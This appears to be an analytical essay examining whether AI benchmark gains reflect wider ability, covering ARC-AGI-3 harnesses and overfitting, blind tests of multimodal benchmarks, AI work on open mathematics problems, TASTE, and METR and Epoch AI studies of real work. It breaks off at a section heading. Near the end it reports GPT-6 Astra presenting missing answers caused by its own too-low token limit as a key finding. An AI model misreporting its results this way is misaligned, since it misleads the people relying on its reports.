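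ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness. In the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning turned off. With reasoning off, the adapted harness had little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from a better record of the game so far. The model could evidently work out the rules, but it often lost track of them when it had to rely on its own notes.

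The choice of harness can also change which model looks best. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness and trails it slightly in the adapted one. The lead in the standard harness may be due to chance, because with only 55 games its margin of error could be as large as 16 points.

OpenAI complained in the summer that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that using one setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports scores from both setups, which seems right, since the standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes.

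### Learning new games or practising for ARC?

ARC Prize worries about two kinds of overfitting. In the simpler kind, someone prepares a system with knowledge of the public games and then scores it on those games. ARC Prize has published a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a much more interesting harness, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests the program's predictions. But their 99% also comes from public games. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with another model and kept the higher score, which would raise the total even if the two models were equally good.

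Private games prevent this, but a lab can still train on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize calls that domain-specific overfitting and thinks it has already happened, by accident or on purpose, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

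That is convincing evidence that the model had been exposed to ARC material. It is weaker evidence of deliberate practice, since ARC puzzles and other people's programs for solving them have been online since 2019. It also doesn't show how many points the exposure added. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that four labs already cited ARC scores in the documents accompanying their models, so labs do have a reason to practise.

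Engineering aimed at the type of game in ARC-AGI-3 can produce a score in the seventies, even with a fairly small model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, from agents running an openly downloadable model on a single graphics card. The agents test guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and save confirmed guesses in files. Frieder didn't train on the test games, although one of his chosen entries used a model trained on recordings of his agents at work. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize keeps systems designed for the benchmark off its official leaderboard, but it can't tell whether a lab has put similar practice into a model's training.

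The dispute over Claude Opus 5 was about this possibility. Opus 5 was the first model to make a large jump on ARC-AGI-3, raising the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, and ARC Prize attributed the jump to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and was level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data specific to the genre.

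Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize answered that one weak game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but by less than on ARC-AGI-3. The smaller gain is hard to interpret because the two benchmarks use different scales. The improvement could also be real under Ning's theory. He compares it to coding, where models first mastered a few popular benchmarks and then became more widely useful as researchers added harder cases.

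*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested models in the summer of 2026 on 70 new text games with hidden rules and goals, 49 of which were kept private. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Opus 5 won 50 games, while the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. Opus 5 couldn't have practised these games, and they look nothing like ARC's grids, so a good part of its skill at discovering rules must extend beyond ARC-AGI-3.

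To check whether finding the rules was the hard part, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules, without any advice on strategy. Its wins rose from 18 to 69. They also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into their text format, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. The same model had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. Five games is a small sample, and the translation may have made the games easier by turning a large grid into a few meaningful symbols. But the result suggests that early models often failed because they couldn't read the grid well, and that part of the later rise in scores came from reading it better.

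ARC Prize disagrees that reading the grid was the obstacle. It cites a harness that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The model could therefore solve a game through the same interface, though the harness may have helped it interpret the grid. ARC Prize also uses the example to argue that specially built harnesses fail on games their designers haven't seen. But neither game is among the three that ARC Prize says the designers worked from, so the example is better evidence that harnesses help on some new games but not others.

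ARC Prize attributes earlier failures more to reasoning. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it reviewed 160 recorded games and found that GPT-5.5 switched between explanations based on familiar games such as Tetris and Frogger, while Opus 4.7 committed to wrong theories. Coding agents read the logs first, so the categories of failure are rough, but they fit the idea that the models were matching new games to old ones. Either poor perception or poor reasoning would encourage that.

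A harness that helps on one set of games may not help on another. Prime Agent, a harness running Opus 5, had reached 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but it did no better than plain Opus 5 on DiG-bench's two hardest tiers. Prime Agent may have been fitted to ARC, or it may have had little to add, because DiG-bench's basic setup already keeps the model's reasoning and its games are usually short enough to fit in memory. The two tiers contain only 20 games, so the comparison could easily miss an improvement of 20 points.

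The later models' scores are much harder to explain by overfitting alone. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, in private games that share few mechanics with the public ones. It invented a compact notation for each game to record objects, rules and planned moves. It may well have learned to do this from practice on similar games, but it still had to discover each new game's rules. Running GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5 on the same private DiG-bench games would help to show how much of the rise from 30% to 100% is specific to ARC's format. If GPT-6.2 Astra won only a few more games than the 50 Opus 5 won, when it could have won 20 more, practice on ARC-like games would become a more likely explanation for the rise.

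ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that solving them doesn't amount to general intelligence. A model that learns such a game in fewer moves than a person may still struggle in one where the rules change or winning isn't clearly defined.

### Commercial games and Game Arena

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. *SIMA 2* (2025) tested the agent in two games that were not part of its game training, Minecraft and the survival game ASKA. The agent clearly outperformed SIMA 1 in both, and DeepMind suggests that its first attempts are approaching those of people new to these games.

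However, SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, whose training data presumably included a great deal about Minecraft. The gain over SIMA 1 may come from that knowledge as well as from skills learned in other games. A fairer comparison would include Gemini without the game training and use a game released after Gemini's training ended. Success in ASKA is somewhat better evidence that skills carry over, because ASKA is less famous than Minecraft.

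Kaggle's Game Arena, which Google DeepMind helped to set up, has language models play one another. It began with chess, and OpenAI's o3 won the first eight-model exhibition, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. A short tournament is a poor measure of strength, so the organisers also published ratings based on more than 40 games between each pair of models, played without tools. In February 2026, they added poker and the social deduction game Werewolf, as Kelly (2026) describes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

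Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then held the top places in all the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. The three games require different skills, so this is some evidence of a generally capable player. But the rankings only compare language models with one another, and the best of them may be far weaker than a dedicated chess program. The games are also old and popular, and people have written a great deal about them. Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) point out in *Cards Against Contamination* that most game benchmarks share this problem and may therefore reward what a model has read. Game Arena's results are evidence that one model can play several well-known games, which none of AlphaZero's separate players could do, but they don't show whether it can learn a new one.

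### Does training on games improve other skills?

Some researchers train language models on games to try to improve their reasoning elsewhere. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model plays simple two-player games against itself and learns from wins and losses. Its scores rose on eight reasoning benchmarks, including several in mathematics, although it had practised no mathematics. A comparison model learned by imitating 25,000 expert game records from a larger model. It also improved on several benchmarks, including the AIME mathematics competition, but scored lower than the self-play model on all eight.

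The researchers looked for the same habits in the model's games and its mathematics. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematical solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems involve a gamble. The overlap alone doesn't show that the model learned these habits from the games, because it may have used them in mathematics before playing the games.

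*Stratagem* (2026) points out that a model rewarded only for winning may learn rules such as "King beats Queen", which are useful in only one card game. Its method gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks transferable, and the paper reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a visual version of this experiment in *Play to Generalize*. They took a small model that accepts images and trained it on simple games such as Snake. This training improved its performance on MathVista, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, although the training included no equations or worked solutions. The model also did better than some models that other researchers had trained specifically on visual reasoning problems, and it kept its general visual skills.

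These comparisons make it likely that the training helped, but they don't show that the games taught the model to reason. Wang and Heckel found that very little practice could raise a base model's mathematics score by tens of points, mostly by making it familiar with the task. Training on games might similarly teach a model to write longer answers, check them and finish in the expected format. SPIRAL's imitation group can't rule this out, because it differed from the self-play group in both training method and training data. A better control would use the same reward-based training for the same number of steps on a task that requires careful formatting but hardly any reasoning, such as copying text into a template. If the game-trained model still did better at mathematics than this control, the games would be a much more convincing explanation for the improvement.

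## Does a lead in images, video or speech reflect wider ability?

A model can answer many questions about an image or video without looking at it. If asked the height of a refrigerator in a video, it can guess the usual height and often be close. The model may also have learned which answers are common in a benchmark. A high score on a visual test can therefore reflect general knowledge or familiarity with the test.

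### Taking the picture away

In a blind test, evaluators ask the same questions without the images and compare the score with chance. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions with the images and 45% without them. Guessing would score 25%, so the model is 20 points above chance without the images, and the images add another 25 points.

Both scores include lucky guesses. If the model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is $k + (1-k)/4$. It can therefore answer 27% of the questions without the images and 60% with them, so the images help it with about 45% of the questions it couldn't answer without them. A rival that scores 75% with the images and 60% without them leads by 5 points, but the images help it with only 38% of such questions, so its lead is poor evidence that it interprets images better.

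The blind score isn't a deduction, though. The model may well look at the picture even when the text alone would be enough.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran blind tests on four leading models and six benchmarks. The models kept 70–80% of their scores on average. That ratio overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses, and one of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. The scores for two of the models are more informative (the blind ones come from the paper's counts of correct answers):

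| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1, with images | GPT-5.1, blind | Gemini 3 Pro, with images | Gemini 3 Pro, blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25% | 76% | 48% | 81% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 66% | 44% | 78% | 38% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 62% | 44% | 69% | 32% |

Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.1 with the images and lower without them, so text shortcuts are unlikely to explain its lead. It may also have declined to answer more often when the images were missing, which would lower its score without them. The paper says that every model's score without the images was larger than its gain from adding them, but by these counts that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on the two scientific benchmarks.

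The wording of the prompt can affect the result of a blind test, in which the model answers without the image. When the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing, models often describe one anyway. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said there was no image and asked for a guess, so a blind test with that prompt can miss some shortcuts.

Asadi and colleagues also dropped every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered correctly blind. This removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but many of those answers could have been lucky guesses. With five options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are also unusually hard. GPT-5.1 scored 15% on what was left of MicroVQA, which is worse than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. The other two models swapped places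 on two of them, but ended up within 2 points of each other, so the new order may be due to chance.

### Training a text-only model on the test

A blind test shows which questions a model can already answer without the images, but not which ones it could learn to answer from patterns in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, look for those patterns by training a text-only model on the test. They split the questions into five groups, train the model on the text and answers of four groups, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each group, so every question has a score from a model that never trained on it.

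| Benchmark | Text-only model before training | After training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench (space in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The text-only model gained most from training on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which generate their questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When a CV-Bench depth question involves books, they are the closer object in 60 cases out of 64. An ordinary blind test can miss such patterns, since the model scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions before training. The model learned almost nothing from patterns in MMMU, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered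 52.3% of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images, probably from general knowledge.

A lab's model can learn such patterns without training on the test itself. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the gain was possible without seeing the video. After the researchers removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to exploit, the same training added 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it, so the model had probably learned some visual skill too.

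A small gain for the text-only model doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound, because a stronger model might find more patterns, and no text-only model can find shortcuts in the images. Still, both checks are easy to run and would be a sensible first step in deciding whether Gemini's unexpectedly high scores on GeoBench reflect better vision.

### What *Benchmark Shadows* tested

Training on benchmark-like data might also make a model narrower in ways its benchmark scores don't show. *Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that benchmark-aligned data improves narrow scores but limits broader development, while models trained on data chosen for wide coverage generalise better. The experiment is much weaker evidence for this than the paper's summary suggests.

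Researchers trained four small text-only models for about 1.2 trillion tokens each. The first two used the same broad data throughout, but with different learning-rate schedules. For the first half of training, the third trained on a tenth of the data, repeated ten times, and the fourth trained on a version that another AI model had rewritten in simpler, more common forms. Both then switched to the broad data.

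Neither altered dataset imitates an actual benchmark, and the paper gives no benchmark scores for the four models and no results on unfamiliar tasks. It compares statistics of their weights instead. The main one is the share of weight matrices in a range that researchers associate with good training:

| Training | Share in the range at the end |
| --- | --- |
| Broad data | 78.6% |
| Broad data, different learning-rate schedule | 61.2% |
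| Repeated data first | 81.3% |
| Simplified data first | 77.2% |

The repeated data did slightly better than the broad data on this measure, and the simplified data did 1.4 points worse. The learning rate had a far larger effect than the choice of data. The measure may be a poor guide to ability. In a separate experiment, removing duplicated prompts from a vision model's training data lowered the share from 61.6% to 58.9%, but scores improved in four of five groups of benchmarks.

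Zou and colleagues also compared existing vision models of about the same size. AndesVL-4B matched Qwen3-VL-4B at reading documents (96.0 against 95.3 on DocVQA) but scored only 27.1 against 51.6 on the mathematics test MathVision. A buyer who looked only at document benchmarks would miss this narrow profile. The cause is unclear, because the models differ in much more than how closely their data resembled benchmarks. Zou and colleagues link AndesVL's weakness to how little its training changed the underlying language model. But training changed InternVL3.5-4B about as little in the layers they compared, and that model scored 54.4 on MathVision.

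### Do video generators reason?

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind claimed that Veo 3, Google's video generator, could solve many visual tasks without training for them. They gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one. They tried 62 tasks informally and measured performance more carefully on seven. With ten attempts per maze, Veo 3 produced at least one correct video for 78% of 5×5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

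Success within ten attempts is a generous measure. If every maze were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 14% of single attempts would solve 78% of mazes within ten attempts. The true single-attempt rate is higher if some mazes are much easier than others. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. On a test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns.

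The Veo service also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and the team says that this model probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. They also gave the mazes to Gemini 2.5 Pro as images, but it couldn't solve them reliably, so the video generator probably helped solve them. It is harder to show that the generator wasn't trained for mazes, since videos of people solving them are common on the web.

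Later tests showed more uneven ability. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) found some potential in Veo 3, but the model often failed when the target was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six video models in *V-ReasonBench* and found that performance varied strongly across types of reasoning.

A more serious objection is that scoring only the last frame can reward a video that reaches the right picture through an impossible sequence of events, such as the red circle passing through a wall. In *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025), Veo 3.1 scored 66% and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 70% when only the last frame counted. Both scored below 30% when the whole video had to be right.

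Wiedemer and colleagues had suggested that video models reason from frame to frame, much as language models reason in written steps. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) disputes this. Video models start from noise and clean up the video over many passes, and the paper's experiments suggest that most of the reasoning happens from one pass to the next. If so, the finished frames don't record how the model found its answer. A video that shows an impossible path still fails a task that asked for a possible one, but it is weaker evidence that the model did no reasoning.

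The most recent evidence comes from another Google DeepMind team with some of the same members. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 on whether examples in the prompt help. To rule out familiarity, they invented a colour change for each pixel:

$$r' = 255 - b, \qquad g' = g, \qquad b' = (r + 128) \bmod 256$$

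where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the original red, green and blue values. With only a written description of the rule, Omni 1.1 did no better than leaving the picture alone. One example lowered its error in 31 of 32 ways of arranging the prompt for still pictures, and four examples usually lowered it further.

The model can evidently use new information, but it may not have worked out the rule. A single finished picture, without the original, helped nearly as much as a before-and-after pair. Nobody could derive the rule from the finished picture alone, so much of the first improvement probably came from seeing what kind of colours to produce. Examples also helped a lot with tasks such as marking body joints, but on a suite of 50 visual reasoning tasks the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Specialised vision models still do better than either generator on the tasks they were built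 for.

Image generators have similar trouble with puzzles. In *GenPuzzle* (2026), where a model has to draw the solution without altering the rest of the puzzle, the best overall score was 40.57, with severe failures on mazes and geometry. A lead in making realistic pictures or videos is therefore weak evidence of a lead in visual reasoning.

### The same questions in speech

Speech allows a more direct comparison, because evaluators can ask the same question in writing and aloud. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) defines the voice reasoning gap as average accuracy in text minus average accuracy in speech on the same tasks. Its text scores come from models that can think for longer before answering, while voice models have to reply quickly. The gap therefore includes the effects of both speech and less thinking.

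That difference can be large. On the agent tasks in *τ-Voice* (2026), GPT-5 scored 85% in text, and the best voice system scored 51% with clean audio and 38% with background noise and varied accents. But GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, scored only 54%. Most of the 34-point gap with clean audio could therefore come from the lack of reasoning time. (Another passage in the paper gives 82% for GPT-5, 76% for GPT-4.1 and up to 68% for voice with clean audio, which also makes the gap smaller against GPT-4.1.)

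A fairer comparison is between a speech model and the text model it is built on. *S³-Bench* (2026) lists science scores for MiMo-7B-Base and its speech counterpart, MiMo-Audio. Accuracy fell from 68% in text to 53% in speech on multiple-choice questions, and from 33% to 13% on open-ended ones. The answer options may have helped the speech model recover from words it misheard. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% on the text version overall, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on spoken questions.

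Even this comparison involves two models with different training. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) gives the same speech models the same questions as text and as speech, and they still answer less accurately from speech. A model's text score is therefore likely to overstate what it can do by voice.

Audio benchmarks also need blind tests, in which models answer without the audio. On *ESCUCHA* (2026), a Spanish speech benchmark, a small text-only Qwen model scored 41%, compared with 23% for random answers. A larger text-only Gemma model scored 19.5%, so an evaluator who had tried only Gemma would have concluded that models couldn't work out the answers from the text alone.

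### What would count as transfer

If images or videos teach a model something general, training on them should improve its performance on tasks that contain neither, such as written problems or choosing actions. The model should be compared with a second one trained on more text instead, using the same amount of computing. Without that comparison, a gain may only show that more training helps. Some experiments with visual games have the same weakness. Outsiders can't run this comparison on leading models because they would have to train each model twice.

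In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 250 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus 75 billion tokens of data with images. On written spatial puzzles without pictures, the second model scored 41.4% and the first 36.0%. They present this as transfer from images to text, but the second model was also trained on 30% more data.

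The scores that the researchers recorded during training allow a comparison at roughly equal computing:

| Total training tokens | Text only | Text and images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 175 billion | 38.2% | 39.0% |
| 200 billion | 37.9% | 35.9% |
| 225 billion | 40.3% | 39.0% |
| 250 billion | 36.0% | 41.9% |

Averaged over the four rows, the scores are 38.1% and 39.0%, a gain of less than one point, although the last row alone shows a gain of 6 points. The scores vary by more than the average gain. A third model, with 50 billion tokens of image data, scored 34.9% at 250 billion tokens, slightly below the text-only model. The case for transfer is therefore weak at this size. Wu and colleagues also estimate that models trained partly on images need 4.7% to 16.9% more computing to predict text as well as a text-only model.

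The image data also contained captions and articles, so even a clear gain might have come from the extra text. Training on the same data with the pictures removed could check this. Raw video avoids the problem. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, added about 520 billion tokens of raw video to the same amount of text. The resulting model predicted ordinary web text slightly better than a text-only model, and a less familiar collection of text slightly worse. This shows that video did little harm to language, but because the video doubled the total training, it doesn't show that video is a better use of computing than more text.

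Other experiments found gains only on visual tasks. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), training a small language model on silent frames added 2.9 points on video benchmarks and 5.1 on image benchmarks. Its scores on mathematics and reasoning in text remained below those of the original model, although the scores of a comparison model without the video training had also fallen. Gains on one visual task can also fail to transfer to another. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trained a model's image-processing component for between 2 and 13 passes through the data. Longer training improved image recognition on ImageNet, but after identical further training on images and text, the model with the shortest image training was best at answering questions about pictures.

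The evidence that visual ability transfers to action is somewhat more encouraging. Tong and colleagues trained models to predict what a camera would see after a given movement, which is useful for planning a route. They found that this ability came mainly from general training on material such as video, and much less from recordings of navigation. Broad visual training therefore helped with a more specific task, but predicting the next view is still a visual task, and a robot would also have to choose where to go.

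## Do gains on tests with checkable answers carry over to open-ended work?

AI labs concentrate on mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the results. It can compare an answer with a stored one, run a program against unit tests, or verify each step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Labs can use the same checker to score a finished model on a benchmark and to train a model by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, the checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

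Automatic marking can be repeated millions of times, but human judgement is slow. For TASTE, a test of judgement about AI safety research, four researchers scored the proposals for each prompt, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. This produced 92 comparisons reliable enough to use, which is enough for a small benchmark but far too few to train a model as one can with automatic marking.

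A lab's research programme could therefore be narrow even if all its scores are accurate and hold up on new problems. The weakness would show only in work that people have to judge, such as choosing a research project or designing a clear chart.

### Unsolved mathematics problems

Open problems provide the strongest evidence that the gains in mathematics are real, because they have no known answer to leak. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI helped to resolve 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models.

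A month earlier, OpenAI had published papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63% of the results settle the whole problem and 27% settle special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Only 21% are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through cases. The rest are mostly general proofs.

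The model also used known methods in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it in its solutions to two problems that, he writes, "could not be farther apart". The model may well have learned the trick from his papers, but it had to find on its own that the trick would help with those problems.

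The answer to an open problem can still leak, because a problem can stay listed as open after someone has solved it. Scientific American reports that AI tools helped to get about 100 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems marked as solved, mostly by finding existing results in the literature. At least two of the solutions were original proofs that needed little human input. The 100 most-discussed problems are much less likely to have a forgotten solution, because so many experts were looking for one.

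Each open problem can also be used only once as a test whose answer could not have leaked. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion".

It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution came from the AI. Epoch AI keeps a list of unsolved problems and counts one as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It withheld that label from one solution because an author said that sharply separating the human and AI reasoning would be practically impossible. The count of 32 includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so it is better evidence of what people and AI can do together than of what AI can do alone.

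### Why a checker matters so much

OpenAI's model produced results for 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, or about 9%. That is a very high rate for open problems, and the failures do little harm as long as someone can reliably identify them. Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof, which a computer can check.

Suppose instead that all 4,000 attempts had produced plausible answers and that the only judge was a person who accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The judge would accept about 298 good answers and 726 bad ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers would be good. A model could therefore be equally able in two fields but much more useful in the one with a reliable checker.

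The mathematical results also didn't test whether the model can decide what is worth proving, because people had already chosen the problems and stated them precisely. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, although he expects that people who understood the new ideas would find uses for them. Even a long list of correct proofs is weak evidence that a model can plan a research project or write something a colleague would want to use.

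### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one open-ended skill. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. They scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

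With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each model's score is about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. If ten models guessed independently, the best would score about 58% on average. The newer models' lower scores are therefore weak evidence that judgement is getting worse. Human researchers' lead over Fable 5 is harder to explain by luck.

Noisy labels don't explain that lead either. Suppose that each pair has a better proposal, and that the benchmark's label and a new researcher are equally likely to identify it, with independent errors. If each is right with probability $q$, they agree with probability

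$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77$$

which gives $q \approx 0.87$. Even a perfect judge would then match only 87% of the labels. A model that matches 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time, still far behind the researchers' 87%. Noise lowers everyone's score, but it lowers the researchers' score too.

The labels record what researchers liked, though, and nobody ran the projects to see which worked. Agreement between the researchers was only 53% before discussion. Discussing the pairs and removing less confident judgements raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised it further. The final labels may partly reflect opinions common among safety researchers. *TastyBench* avoids expert opinion by asking models to predict how quickly papers gain citations. Leading models were bad at that too, but its authors suspect that citations are a flawed measure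 of good research.

Fable 5 may also have judged the proposals by the wrong standard. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If those pairs are among the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same prompt. A model guessing at random would do that badly only about 1.5% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Better instructions might correct that, so the 60% score probably understates what the model could do.

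### Would maintainers merge the code?

Code is only partly checkable. A complete Lean proof establishes the theorem, but unit tests run a program on a limited set of cases, and they don't check whether the code is readable or follows a project's conventions. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes as they normally review code, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

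The five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, attempted 95 tasks each. Their fixes passed the automatic tests in 265 of the 475 cases (56%), but the maintainers would have merged fixes in only about 21% of all cases.

Maintainers are also inconsistent. METR gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI merge rate by 0.68, which raises it from 21% to about 31%. By METR's figures, the remaining gap between automatic and human grading averages 24 percentage points.

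The 68% is based on only 47 human fixes, so its margin of error is about 13 points. But maintainers' inconsistency could explain the whole gap only if they accepted fewer than 40% of good human fixes, so the automatic tests clearly passed many fixes that maintainers didn't want.

The gap doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of ability. Maintainers rejected some fixes because they didn't solve the problem or because they broke other code, and these are real failures. They rejected others for poor style or ignoring the project's standards, which better prompting might prevent. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their code after feedback. For these reasons, METR says it hasn't shown a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

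Automatic tests can also reject good code, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 tasks it checked, but that sample is too small to rule out a larger problem. Cognition's FrontierCode includes maintainers' standards in its grading, which should narrow the gap if the graders apply them well.

### A research organisation tries to automate itself

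Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In a November follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

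Some of the October failures look like poor judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Slow organisations and inconsistent graders do not explain this mistake. Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design is less clear-cut. The model had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart, and people can reasonably disagree about how much clutter is too much.

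A score of 65% doesn't mean the models can do 65% of the work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, this rises to about 60%, and at 99% to about 90%. Models can therefore improve a great deal while finishing almost no tasks to the required standard, and then start to finish many of them within a short time.

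Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch AI partly automated that step and dropped it from the evaluation. Dropping it makes sense for measuring the remaining tasks, but the average can then stay below 100% even as models take over more of the work. People may also struggle to meet the employee standard. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes, so it would help to see how employees' first drafts score on the same requirements.

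### From more code to more software

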